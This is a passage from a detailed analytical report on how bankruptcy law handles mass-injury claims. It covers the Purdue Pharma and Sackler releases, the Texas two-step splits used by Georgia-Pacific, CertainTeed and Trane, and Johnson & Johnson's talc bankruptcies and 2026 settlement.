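The trusts help explain why lawyers would do this. The more products a claimant admitted working with, the smaller Garlock's share of the blame. Many of the other manufacturers were bankrupt and so absent from the courtroom. A claimant could tell a jury about Garlock's gaskets, say little about anyone's insulation, and later describe the insulation to the trusts. The trusts also made this harder to detect. Of the 52 trusts whose payment rules GAO reviewed, 33 had provisions to keep claimants' information confidential.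 Defence lawyers wanted more disclosure, while claimants' lawyers replied that defendants could already subpoena the information and that publishing it would expose private records.

The 15 cases were not a random or representative sample. They show that the practice existed, but they are too few to explain a gap of about $1 billion. Much of that gap comes from the choice of method.

In June 2014, the claimants' committee asked Hodges to reopen the record and accused Garlock of a "fraud upon the court". Legal Newsline's *Garlock responds to fraud claims by asbestos claimants committee* reports that the company called the accusation "remarkably thin" and said it did not concern the scientific evidence behind the ruling. In December, Hodges refused the request, Claims Journal (2014) reported.

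### Purdue and the Sacklers

Section 524(g) lets a court protect people who are not bankrupt, but only from asbestos claims. For decades, some bankruptcy courts approved similar third-party releases in other mass torts without a statute like it. The practice ended with the case of Purdue Pharma, which filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over OxyContin.

Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, offered to pay up to $6 billion into its bankruptcy plan. In exchange, they wanted a court order ending every present and future opioid claim against them, including the claims of victims who refused to consent. None of them filed for bankruptcy or made all their assets available to creditors. The bankruptcy court approved the plan, a district court struck it down and an appeals court restored it, as Howe recounts in *Supreme Court blocks OxyContin bankruptcy plan*.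 The US Trustee, the arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which rejected the plan by five votes to four on 27 June 2024.

The Sacklers' side said the Bankruptcy Code allowed the release because its list of what a plan may contain ends with "any other appropriate provision" that is consistent with the rest of the Code. Justice Gorsuch answered that the earlier items on the list all concern the debtor's own rights and obligations, and that a general phrase at the end of a list should cover only things of the same kind. He also found no sign that courts had used such a power before Congress wrote the present Code in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024).

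The release also gave the Sacklers more than a bankrupt debtor could get. The law firm McDermott lists three differences that the Court noted. A debtor normally has to hand over virtually all its assets. A discharge does not cover claims for fraud or for wilful and malicious injury, and it cannot take away a creditor's right to a jury trial over a personal injury or death. JURIST's *US Supreme Court strikes down controversial bankruptcy provision shielding Sackler family* (2024) quotes Gorsuch as writing that the Sacklers wanted to "pay less than the code ordinarily requires and receive more than it normally permits."

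Congress made an exception for asbestos in section 524(g), and the majority treated that as evidence against the Sacklers. It reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed to authorise these releases for asbestos, with so many conditions, if judges could already grant them in any bankruptcy. Gorsuch left it to Congress to decide whether opioids deserved similar treatment. He did not rule on releases that claimants agree to, or on plans that companies had already carried out. Later cases, including the one over Johnson & Johnson's talc, raised the question of what counts as agreement.

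Justice Kavanaugh's dissent is the best statement of why a victim might want the Sacklers released from liability. Purdue had promised to cover many of the family's legal costs and liabilities, so a suit against a Sackler could drain the company's estate. The family would contribute its billions only if it was protected from further suits. Without the releases, he wrote, there was "no good reason to believe" that victims or governments would ever recover anything. He thought the majority had protected the rights of a minority who wanted to sue, to the detriment of more than 100,000 people who would rather be paid.

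The outcome was better than he expected. The parties negotiated again, and on 18 November 2025 a bankruptcy judge confirmed a new plan that more than 99 per cent of voting creditors supported, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The plan took effect on 1 May 2026 and is worth about $7.4 billion. Purdue was due to pay about $900 million that day, and the Sacklers were due to pay more than $1.5 billion that day and another $1.4 billion by May 2029, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026). The family's payments run over 15 years and could reach $7 billion, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement*. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which may not market opioids.

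Only people who accept the payments give up the right to sue the Sacklers. The Court's ruling delayed victims' payments by nearly two years, but it gave them this choice, which the first plan had denied them, and drew more money from the family. The family did not keep everything it took out of Purdue. OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that, according to the family, nearly half went to taxes for the business.

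Individuals get a small part of the total. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* puts their share at roughly $850 million, with most of the rest going to fight addiction. Some people fear they will get nothing because they can no longer find prescriptions from decades ago.

Purdue may be an unusually easy case for a deal based on consent. Governments held many of the largest claims, and 55 attorneys general signed, so the Sacklers could settle with most of their powerful opponents at once. An owner facing claims from 100,000 individuals would find that harder. Every person who keeps the right to sue makes a settlement worth less to the owner, who may then offer less to the people willing to settle.

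## The Texas two-step: a solvent company's injury claims in bankruptcy

After *Purdue*, asbestos is the one mass tort in which a bankruptcy court can still permanently bar victims who refuse to settle from suing a company that never filed for bankruptcy. Some company has to file, though, and it must then work under a judge's supervision, disclose its finances and generally not pay its owners ahead of its creditors. In 2017 the paper and building-products company Georgia-Pacific avoided these requirements by creating a new company to hold its asbestos claims and putting only that company into bankruptcy. Lawyers now call this the Texas two-step, with the split as the first step and the filing as the second.

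### Dividing Georgia-Pacific

Georgia-Pacific belongs to the conglomerate Koch Industries and makes Brawny paper towels and Dixie cups. Its asbestos claims came largely from its 1965 purchase of Bestwall Gypsum, which made a joint compound containing small amounts of asbestos. According to Bestwall LLC's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed at the Supreme Court, claimants' lawyers turned to Georgia-Pacific, until then a minor defendant, after the companies with most of the liability went bankrupt.

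In 2017 Georgia-Pacific converted itself from a Delaware company into a Texas one. Texas law allows a "divisional merger", in which one company splits into two or more and a plan assigns each asset and each debt to one of them. Georgia-Pacific divided into a new Georgia-Pacific, which kept nearly all the assets and operations, and Bestwall LLC, which took the asbestos claims and a small share of the assets.

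If the company had stopped there, the claimants would have had a strong fraudulent-transfer case, much like the one against Kerr-McGee. So the new Georgia-Pacific, the operating company, also signed a funding agreement with Bestwall, the company that took the claims. It promised to cover whatever Bestwall could not pay on its own, including the cost of a section 524(g) trust, with no upper limit and no duty on Bestwall to repay. On paper, the claimants could still draw on all of Georgia-Pacific's wealth.

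Bestwall then filed for Chapter 11 in the Western District of North Carolina. The automatic stay halted lawsuits against Bestwall, but it did not protect the new Georgia-Pacific, which had not filed for bankruptcy. Bestwall therefore asked the judge for an injunction barring claimants from pursuing the same asbestos claims against its affiliates. The judge granted it in 2019, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in 2023.

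### Two accounts of the delay

The fullest account of what happened next is the claimants' petition asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, Official Committee of Asbestos Claimants of Bestwall LLC's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The committee says that Georgia-Pacific was worth $20.7 billion in 2017, and that litigating and paying asbestos claims cost it at most $200 million a year. It also says that in the year before the bankruptcy filing, Georgia-Pacific paid Koch a $2 billion dividend, enough to cover ten years of those costs.

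About 64,000 people had claims when Bestwall filed. Bestwall has paid them nothing since, and nearly 25,000 of them have died with their claims unresolved. The stay has kept at least another 21,300 people from seeking compensation. Georgia-Pacific has kept paying its other creditors. Its value has grown to about $28 billion, and it paid its owners $3.5 billion in 2023 and $3.6 billion in 2024.

Many of the people who died would have died in these years whatever the courts did, and not all of them had cases close to trial. Only 22,000 of the 64,000 claims were active, and 13,300 were on "inactive" dockets. But mesothelioma kills so quickly that even a short halt in litigation means some patients die before they receive compensation.

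Bestwall replies that the ordinary courts were already slow. When it filed for bankruptcy, three-quarters of the claims had been pending for at least ten years, and 55 per cent for at least fifteen. It has put $1 billion into a settlement fund for claimants, and says a trust is the only way to pay all of them fairly and promptly. It also points to the safeguards in section 524(g), including the requirement that claimants approve a deal by a 75 per cent vote, which prevents a company from simply imposing one.

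Bestwall blames the committee for the delay, citing its repeated motions to dismiss, its appeals and its resistance to handing over information. The Fourth Circuit partly agreed in 2023, writing that the claimants' representatives had "relentlessly attempted to circumvent the bankruptcy proceeding". But Bestwall also chose a slow route. The judge rejected a plan the creditors had proposed and, at Bestwall's urging, began a process to estimate what the mesothelioma claims against it are worth. Fact-finding was scheduled to run until November 2026 and expert work until August 2027, with a trial starting in November 2027.

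That estimate will not bind the creditors, who must still vote on a plan. In Garlock's bankruptcy the judge confirmed a plan four years after the estimation trial. At the same pace Bestwall would have a plan in late 2031, 14 years after it filed.

### Why wealth protects a debtor in the Fourth Circuit

The committee first asked the bankruptcy judge to dismiss the case in 2018. The Bankruptcy Code lets a judge dismiss a Chapter 11 case "for cause", and appeals courts agree that a filing in bad faith can be cause. They disagree about how much weight to give a company's ability to pay.

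The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, requires a company filing for bankruptcy to be in financial distress. In 2023 it ordered the dismissal of the first bankruptcy over Johnson & Johnson's talc, reasoning that a debtor that is not in distress cannot show that its petition serves a valid bankruptcy purpose. The distress must also be immediate enough to justify filing now, so a forecast of heavy claims in twenty years may not qualify.

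Under the Fourth Circuit's test, which comes from the 1989 case *Carolin*, a judge may dismiss a bankruptcy case only if the reorganisation is objectively futile and the debtor filed in subjective bad faith. The debtor in *Carolin* had no significant assets, and for such a company it makes sense to ask whether a reorganisation could work. Bestwall, however, could draw on billions of dollars, so its reorganisation was clearly not futile, and the judge never had to decide why it had filed. She later remarked on the irony that a lack of financial distress helps a debtor survive a motion to dismiss.

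In 2023, a South Carolina bankruptcy judge went further and let a bankruptcy continue even though he found bad faith and thought the debtor was so financially healthy that there was essentially nothing to reorganise. The committee's petition cites the case.

Bestwall says the committee exaggerates the difference between the courts. In 2007 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a bankruptcy case that a solvent business had filed to avoid eviction, partly because the business had no financial difficulties. So courts there can dismiss a wealthy debtor's case. But that business had no unsecured creditors, while Bestwall has tens of thousands, and a section of the Bankruptcy Code is designed for claims like theirs. A solvent company facing many asbestos claims is therefore much less likely to have its bankruptcy case dismissed in the Fourth Circuit than in the Third.

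Companies also benefit from different funding agreements under the two tests. A generous promise of funding helps to defend the split against a fraudulent-transfer suit, because the claimants can still reach the old company's wealth. In the Third Circuit, however, the same promise makes it harder to show financial distress. In the Fourth Circuit it helps the company defend both the split and the bankruptcy filing, which largely explains why companies that split in this way have preferred to file there.

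The Bankruptcy Code's wording supports the Fourth Circuit's approach. Its sixteen examples of cause for dismissal include neither bad faith nor a lack of financial distress. Congress required cities to be insolvent to file for bankruptcy, but not companies filing under Chapter 11. An earlier law required companies to file in good faith, and according to Bestwall, the Code's drafters dropped that requirement because it led to expensive disputes at the start of a case. Judges can still ask whether a debtor proposed its plan in good faith, but only at the end of the case.

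There is also a practical argument, familiar from Johns-Manville, that if a company can't file for bankruptcy until it runs out of money, it will have nothing left for the people who fall ill last.

That argument is weaker for Georgia-Pacific. The bankruptcy judge found "sufficient financial distress", given the claims already pending and those expected up to 2050 and beyond. But if asbestos had kept costing the company $200 million a year until 2050, the total would have been $6.6 billion, less than a third of what the company was worth in 2017, even without discounting future payments. Annual costs could have risen, but only a very large increase would have threatened the company.

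### Nine years without a ruling on good faith

The claimants' challenges have gone to the Fourth Circuit several times and to the Supreme Court twice, but no appeals court has decided whether Bestwall filed in good faith.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Bankruptcy court | Refuses to dismiss, because reorganisation is not futile |
| November 2019 | Fourth Circuit | Declines to hear an appeal |
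| June 2023 | Fourth Circuit | Upholds the injunction protecting the new Georgia-Pacific |
| February 2024 | Bankruptcy court | Finds that it has jurisdiction and declines to reconsider good faith |
| August 2025 | Fourth Circuit | Agrees on jurisdiction, two to one |
| October 2025 | Fourth Circuit, all active judges | Refuses to rehear the case, eight to six |
| June 2026 | Supreme Court | Refuses to hear the case |

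By 2023 the committee had lost its argument about bad faith, so it turned to the Constitution. It argued that the Bankruptcy Clause lets Congress make laws only on "the subject of Bankruptcies", that a company able to pay everyone is not bankrupt, and that the court therefore had no jurisdiction over the case. The committee could still raise this argument because a party can object to a court's jurisdiction at any time.

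The panel's majority answered in August 2025 that a court has jurisdiction over a bankruptcy case because the case arises under a federal law, the Bankruptcy Code. The majority did not decide the separate question of whether Congress has the power to open bankruptcy to a rich company, and it said the appeal was not about the validity of the two-step.

Judge King dissented. He said that Georgia-Pacific had created Bestwall to force thousands of state-law claims into a federal court, and he would have limited bankruptcy to debtors in real financial distress. Judge Agee, who agreed with the majority, replied that King's reading would void bankruptcies that Congress has long allowed, including those of ordinary consumers, who do not have to prove that they are insolvent.

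*Brief of Senator Richard Durbin, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, and Senator Josh Hawley* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to take the case. Durbin and Whitehouse are Democrats and Hawley is a Republican, so the manoeuvre has critics in both parties. The Court refused on 1 June 2026. A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, and the justices had an easy reason to refuse because the appeals court had not ruled on either of the questions the committee most wanted answered.

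By then the Fourth Circuit had said more about good faith in another case. CertainTeed, a building-products company owned by the French group Saint-Gobain, did its own two-step in 2019 and left its asbestos claims with a company called DBMP. Michael and Ann Herlihy and the estate of Peter Bergrud asked the courts to lift the stay so they could sue DBMP in state court. A divided panel refused in February 2026, as Thompson Coburn's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) reports. The majority wrote in *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) that it is "hard to argue" that a company meeting the conditions of section 524(g) has acted in bad faith. It reasoned that Congress had recognised "a different form of financial distress", meaning a large and unpredictable stream of future claims. The full court declined to rehear the case in April.

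Under this reasoning, almost any solvent company with enough asbestos claims could qualify. But the reasoning depends on section 524(g), so it would be of little help to a company whose product injured people in some other way.

### Is the promise worth anything?

Claimants who cannot get a bankruptcy dismissed may still be able to undo the split that came before it. In DBMP's case, they are trying to do this by arguing under fraudulent-transfer law that DBMP received too little for what it lost in the split.

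According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*, DBMP received $25 million in cash, a siding and trim business valued at about $150 million, and an uncapped funding agreement. The cash was less than a year's expected spending on asbestos claims. If the funding agreement is worthless, DBMP took on all of CertainTeed's asbestos claims in return for about $175 million of assets. But if DBMP can enforce the agreement in full, it can draw on all of the new CertainTeed's assets, and the claimants may be no worse off than before the split.

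The claimants argue that the funding agreement does not count as value at all. Fraudulent-transfer law excludes from its definition of value an unperformed promise to "furnish support" to the debtor. On 6 August 2026 the claimants' lawyers told Judge Ashley Edwards that the agreement is such a promise, in effect an IOU. Neifeld, in *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement*, notes that no court had ruled on this question in a two-step case.

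CertainTeed and Saint-Gobain replied that the agreement is an enforceable contract and that "support" in this law means personal care, as in a promise to look after a sick grandmother. They argued that if the term covered business funding, creditors could attack almost any commercial agreement to provide money.

The companies have the better reading of the exclusion, which makes most sense as an answer to a familiar trick in which a debtor gives his house to his son in return for a promise of care. Creditors cannot seize that care, so even a sincere promise is worthless to them. But a bankrupt company can enforce a promise to pay cash and use the money to pay its debts. The federal version also mentions support for a "relative of the debtor", which fits families far better than companies.

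But an enforceable promise may be worth less than the assets it replaced. Its value depends on the finances of the company that made it, and that company can weaken them by paying dividends. DBMP would also have to enforce the contract against its own affiliate, the new CertainTeed. DBMP's managers have a duty to its creditors, but claimants have reason to wonder how firmly they would enforce the contract.

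The claimants have not been entirely consistent about the funding agreement. In 2021 their committee asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina to let every claim go ahead in the ordinary courts, with awards paid under the agreement. The committee now argues that the agreement has no legal value. Companies that use the two-step have a similar problem, because they say both that they can pay every claim in full and that the claims have put them in financial distress.

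Judge Edwards has since ruled that a funding agreement can count as value, and called for a trial on whether the restructuring was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*. The claimants therefore failed to win without a trial, but they can still win the case. On the day she ruled, DBMP's claimants also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a debtor that files as part of a two-step lacks good faith, which would be grounds for lifting the stay. Their petition raises that question more directly than the Bestwall petition could.

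The two sides are also fighting over documents that DBMP withheld as privileged. On 31 August 2026 a district judge refused to let DBMP and its affiliates appeal against a ruling on privilege, according to the docket tracker ElevenFlo. Kerr-McGee's defence failed in large part because of its internal papers, so the outcome of the privilege dispute could matter a good deal if the claimants try to prove that CertainTeed meant to hinder or delay its creditors.

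### Aldrich Pump

The industrial manufacturer Trane Technologies used the same manoeuvre in 2020. Its units Aldrich Pump and Murray Boiler filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina, facing roughly 100,000 asbestos lawsuits, according to ABI's *Trane Technologies Unit Files for Bankruptcy Over Asbestos Lawsuits*. Trane said it wanted to create a trust that would pay "legitimate" claims. Whitley (2021), in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Regarding Order*, extended the stay's protection to companies in the group that had not filed for bankruptcy.

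In this case, the committee for current claimants asked Judge Whitley to dismiss the bankruptcies. The representative for future claimants opposed dismissal and backed the plan the companies had proposed in September 2021, Reorg Research (2023) reported.

In August 2025 the committee asked to replace some members who had died. Eight of the 11 had died years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trane Unit Seeks Probe After Asbestos Claimant Death Disclosures* (2025), and Aldrich asked for permission to investigate. The disclosure embarrassed both sides, because it raised the question of whom the committee's lawyers had been consulting in those years and showed how long a fatally ill person can wait for payment in a bankruptcy.

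A new judge, Lena Mansori James, sent the parties back to mediation in December 2025 and agreed to hold a trial to estimate the claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Trane Technologies Unit to Mediate, Hold Claims Trial* (2025) reports. By the summer of 2026, the court was setting ground rules for the trial. It excluded the committee's estimate of claims for illnesses other than mesothelioma and held that the parties must estimate those claims by applying a formula to the mesothelioma estimate, according to ElevenFlo. Any error in the mesothelioma estimate will therefore carry over into the estimate for other illnesses.

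### What a company gains when its promise has no limit

If the funding agreements are sound, Georgia-Pacific and CertainTeed have not escaped their debts in the way Kerr-McGee tried to. They gain by changing when they pay, how each side bargains until then, and who decides how much they owe.

An uncapped promise covers whatever the company owes, so anything that lowers that figure makes the promise cheaper to keep. The district where these companies filed is a good place to seek a lower figure. It includes Charlotte, where a judge accepted Garlock's low estimate, as Insurance Journal's *EnPro’s Garlock Wins Trial on Asbestos Liability; Judge Hits Claimants’ Lawyers* (2014) reported. The next judge may rule differently, but any estimate gives both sides a number to bargain around, and a debtor would much rather start from one like Garlock's than from what juries had been awarding.

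Most cases never reach a jury, but a company settles a mesothelioma case partly because it fears what a jury might award after hearing from a dying worker. Once the stay begins, no trial date is approaching, so the company has less reason to improve its offer. People with injury claims keep a legal right to a jury trial, as Bestwall points out, but the right to a trial after the bankruptcy ends is of very little use to someone with two years to live.

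Delay itself saves a company money unless it has to pay interest. A company that can earn 5 per cent a year needs only $614 million today to pay $1 billion in ten years, so a ten-year delay without interest cuts the cost of compensation by nearly two-fifths. If a plan added full interest, the company would gain nothing from the delay, but the money would still come too late for claimants who had died. A company that expected a long delay without interest when it was deciding how much to spend on safety would have a correspondingly weaker reason to spend it, even though it could easily pay in full.

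Claimants have bargaining power because no section 524(g) plan can pass without their votes, but a deadlock hurts them much more than it hurts the company's owners. In an ordinary Chapter 11 case, the business is in bankruptcy, so its owners want to get out quickly. After a two-step, the operating company trades normally and its owners collect dividends. The debtor's legal bills are a minor expense for a group worth $28 billion, while the claimants grow older without being paid.

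Keeping the business out of bankruptcy can be justified. The money for the claims will come from the business, and a filing by Georgia-Pacific itself could have unsettled suppliers, customers and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with asbestos. A judge could keep most of that benefit and still put pressure on the owners, for example by granting the injunction that protects the operating company only if dividends are limited or the sickest claimants receive interim payments.

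Future claimants have the most to gain from a trust. They lose nothing while the stay lasts, because they are not ill yet, and money placed in a trust now would be safe if Georgia-Pacific failed in 2040. That gives their representative in Aldrich Pump a good reason to support the company's plan. But their representatives in the other two cases sided with the claimants. Bestwall's joined the appeal against the injunction that protects the new Georgia-Pacific, and DBMP's joined both the request to send the claims back to the ordinary courts and the suit to undo the split.

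## Johnson & Johnson's talc claims: three bankruptcies and a settlement

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) is far richer than Georgia-Pacific. Between 2021 and 2025 it tried three times to use bankruptcy to resolve claims that its baby powder caused cancer, and courts dismissed all three cases. J&J then agreed to settle most of the claims without bankruptcy. The talc claimants have therefore seen both a bankruptcy plan and an out-of-court deal and can compare the two, which Bestwall's claimants can't yet do.

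### One powder, two diseases

Talc is a soft mineral that sometimes forms near asbestos. Some users of J&J's powder say it contained asbestos and gave them mesothelioma. A far larger group, mostly women who used the powder on their genitals for years, say it caused ovarian cancer. J&J denies both claims, says its talc is safe and contains no asbestos, and blames the lawsuits on "junk science" (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). The company stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic in 2024, but that classification doesn't measure how often talc causes cancer.

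The two diseases raise different problems of proof. Asbestos causes most mesothelioma, so the parties usually dispute whose asbestos it was. Ovarian cancer is more common and has many causes. If the powder raised a user's risk by 30 per cent, 100 of every 130 cases among users would have happened anyway, and the powder would be responsible for only 23 per cent. A claimant normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused her own illness, so on those figures she would need evidence specific to her case that talc was the more likely cause.

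This did not trouble every jury. In 2018 a jury in St Louis awarded $4.69 billion to 22 women with ovarian cancer. A Missouri appeals court cut the award to about $2.1 billion, and J&J paid after the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in June 2021. In other cases judges threw out large awards, and J&J won some trials outright. Johnson & Johnson (2025) counted 16 wins in 17 ovarian cancer trials over 11 years. That count must treat overturned verdicts as wins and the St Louis trial, which cost J&J more than $2 billion, as a single loss.

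### LTL Management and the $61 billion promise

Four months after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, J&J split its consumer subsidiary under Texas law. A new company, LTL Management, took on the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina two days later. About 38,000 ovarian cancer lawsuits and several hundred mesothelioma suits were then pending. The North Carolina court moved the case to New Jersey, J&J's home state, where the Third Circuit's stricter test for good faith applied.

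J&J committed $2 billion to a trust at the outset. It also signed a funding agreement that let LTL draw on J&J and the consumer business up to the value of that business, which Fortune (2023) put at more than $61 billion. The old subsidiary had spent roughly $4.5 billion on talc verdicts, settlements and legal costs in the previous five years, a rate at which $61 billion would have lasted nearly 70 years.

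The bankruptcy judge, Michael Kaplan, let the case continue in 2022, but the Third Circuit ordered it dismissed in January 2023. Kaplan had considered what the claims might cost if J&J had to try thousands of them and lost heavily. The appeals court thought such forecasts too speculative, because the company had been settling cases, winning some and getting other awards reduced. It looked at LTL's own finances and found that LTL was not in financial distress, since it could draw on money from J&J, which had one of the strongest balance sheets in the world.

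### Back in court about two hours later

Kaplan dismissed the case on 4 April 2023, and LTL filed again about two hours later. This time its lawyers tried to make it look less well funded. They had replaced the old backstop with an $8.9 billion settlement commitment and argued that this would be LTL's only financial resource, as Fortune reported. The offer was more than four times the original $2 billion, and J&J said about 60,000 claimants supported it.

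A committee of claimants from the first case opposed the second filing. LTL had given up an agreement that let it draw on more than $61 billion, and it was hard to see what it had received in return. This was a problem for J&J because giving up the agreement looked like a transfer that creditors could undo if LTL was insolvent without it, and if LTL was still solvent, it was in no more financial distress than before.

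Kaplan found that LTL could still draw on an affiliate worth about $30 billion and was not in immediate financial distress, so he dismissed the second case in July 2023. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal a year later. The courts therefore never had to decide whether a rich corporate group may make a subsidiary eligible for bankruptcy by withdrawing its financial support.

When J&J separated its consumer health business, Kenvue, in August 2023, it kept the American and Canadian talc liabilities and agreed to cover any that fell on Kenvue. Kerr-McGee, by contrast, had left its old liabilities with the weaker company.

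### Red River and the disputed vote

J&J sought claimants' votes before its third bankruptcy filing. In May 2024 it announced a plan for current and future ovarian cancer claims, with mesothelioma claims to be settled separately (Johnson & Johnson, 2024). Claimants had three months to vote, and the plan needed 75 per cent support. On the last day, a Business Wire notice, *FINAL DEADLINE*, reminded women who had voted no that they could still switch to yes.

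In September J&J raised its offer by $1.75 billion, and a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in Texas, outside the Third Circuit. Johnson & Johnson (2024) reported that about 83 per cent of current claimants supported the plan, as did the representative of future claimants.

Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on 31 March 2025 after a two-week trial. *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025), a memo by the law firm Cadwalader, summarizes his reasons. He found that thousands of claimants had too little time to vote and that several law firms had voted on behalf of clients without their direct authority. In one instance, thousands of votes against the plan were changed to votes for it, in violation of the plan's own counting rules. Lopez refused to certify any of the vote.

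The 83 per cent vote in favour was only eight percentage points above the 75 per cent the plan needed. If 90,000 people had voted, 74,700 would have been in favour, 7,200 more than required.

The plan would have failed even if the vote had been valid, because it also protected more than 700 companies and people who had not filed for bankruptcy. Lopez found that many of these parties faced possible liabilities of their own, which section 524(g) does not cover. J&J's witnesses and lawyers had said the plan would not work unless it protected them.

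Releasing these parties without the victims' consent also conflicted with *Purdue*, which the Supreme Court had decided three months before the filing. Red River argued that the Court had left open whether plans that pay victims in full could include such releases, and that its plan did pay in full. Lopez disagreed, because a verdict against J&J had already exceeded what the plan would pay. He also distinguished damages that a court can calculate from a contract from damages estimated from past settlements. Few mass-tort plans could meet that standard, because nobody knows what full payment for a cancer would be until a jury sets a figure, and bankruptcy is meant to avoid jury trials.

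Lopez dismissed the case instead of letting J&J repair the plan. The voting problems counted against the debtor's good faith, and Red River was not an operating company with jobs to save. J&J decided not to appeal. It said it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts and reverse about $7 billion of its reserves for the bankruptcy.

### What juries did next

In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury ordered J&J to pay $966 million to the family of Mae Moore, who had died of mesothelioma. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) describes her as a lifelong user of the baby powder. In December a Baltimore jury awarded more than $1.5 billion to Cherie Craft, who also had mesothelioma. J&J said it would appeal both verdicts.

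Courts rarely uphold awards like these in full, as the St Louis case showed. The Moore award consisted of $16 million in compensation and $950 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, which would limit her family's total award to about $160 million. Other mesothelioma verdicts were far smaller. Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reported that a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million against J&J for causing one user's mesothelioma but found that it had not caused the user's death. The user also had a heart condition.

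Ovarian cancer trials had mixed results. A Los Angeles jury awarded $40 million to two women in December 2025, and a Philadelphia jury found for another woman early in 2026. J&J won a trial in Los Angeles in June, according to Fierce Pharma's *With $5.5B settlement offer, J&J could be on its way*.

Most of the ovarian cancer claims were pending before a single federal judge in New Jersey, and none of those had reached a jury. In January 2026 a special master, a lawyer appointed to help the judge, recommended letting the claimants' experts testify that the powder could cause cancer. Bloomberg Law's *J&J's Looming Talc Suits Overshadow Upbeat 2026 Sales Guidance* (2026) reported that J&J's shares fell by as much as 3.5 per cent the next day. The same month, a court dismissed a suit in which claimants alleged that J&J's restructurings were fraudulent transfers. The dismissal hurt the talc claimants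 less than it would have hurt Bestwall's, because they could now sue J&J itself.

The claimants struggled to prove what had caused each woman's cancer. They withdrew the experts who were to testify about this in two test cases after a hearing on the experts' methods. On 22 July the judge ordered claimants to show why he should not dismiss the remaining claims for lack of such proof. The order gave J&J a chance to defeat tens of thousands of claims at once, though Holly Froum, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Claims Journal, thought a dismissal unlikely.

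### The July 2026 settlement

Five days later J&J announced a $5.5 billion settlement of about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims. The company will pay at most $3 billion in 2027 and the rest no earlier than 2028. The deal depends on at least 95 per cent of the claims being included, so no more than about 3,800 can stay out.

Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the agreement sets a value for each qualifying claim and does not cap the total. Chris Seeger, a claimants' lawyer who helped negotiate the deal, thought J&J might pay $7 billion or more. The deal does not cover women who fall ill or sue later.

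In its third-quarter results, J&J still called the settlement "proposed", which suggests that the company had not yet confirmed the 95 per cent. Its adjusted earnings for that quarter, which exclude one-off charges such as the settlement, were $2.59 a share, or about $6.2 billion on its 2.4 billion shares. The entire $5.5 billion is therefore less than J&J earned in those three months on that measure.

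### Comparing the offers

Reports of the offers are confusing because some give the total of all future payments and others give their present value, the equivalent sum if paid immediately. News reports and law firms put the Red River plan at $8 billion to $10 billion. J&J's figure of "approximately $8 billion" appears to be a present value, since the earlier plan's present value of $6.475 billion plus the $1.75 billion increase equals $8.225 billion.

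| Date | Offer | Claims covered | Amount | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | First LTL case | All current and future talc claims | $2bn | Initial commitment, with the funding agreement behind it |
| April 2023 | Second LTL case | All current and future talc claims | $8.9bn | Present value, paid over 25 years |
| May 2024 | Plan put to a vote | Current and future ovarian cancer claims | $6.475bn | Present value; about $8bn in total payments |
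| September 2024 | Red River | Current and future ovarian cancer claims | About $8.2bn | Present value |
| July 2026 | Settlement | About 76,000 existing ovarian cancer claims | $5.5bn, uncapped | Total payments, from 2027 |

The drop from $8.9 billion to $6.475 billion was not simply a worse offer, because the later plan left out mesothelioma.

### Would bankruptcy have paid more?

Claimants turned down $8.2 billion and ended up with $5.5 billion, as J&J's supporters can point out, but the larger sum would have had to cover more people. Cadwalader put the number of claims in Red River at more than 90,000, and the plan would also have had to pay women who fell ill over the next few decades.

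The Red River bankruptcy plan would have paid 90,000 people an average of about $91,000 each if none of its money had gone to future claimants. The settlement pays an average of about $72,000 on each of 76,000 claims, or $92,000 if Seeger's figure of $7 billion is right. Its payments also come later than the plan's first payments would have. Discounted to September 2024 at 5 per cent a year, payments made in 2027 and early 2028 are worth about 14 per cent less, which lowers the settlement averages to roughly $62,000 and $79,000.

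The comparison then depends on how much of the plan's money the trust would have kept for future claimants:

- If it kept less than about an eighth, current claimants would have done better under Red River, even if the settlement reaches $7 billion.
- If it kept more than about a third, they do better under the settlement, even at $5.5 billion.

A share somewhere in this range seems likely for a trust meant to last 25 years, so current claimants probably did not lose much on average. But these are only averages, and each scheme would pay some women far more than others and some nothing. The settlement would pay faster. Seeger expects all the claims to be paid within 18 months, compared with more than a decade under the plan, although he helped negotiate the deal and so has reason to praise it.

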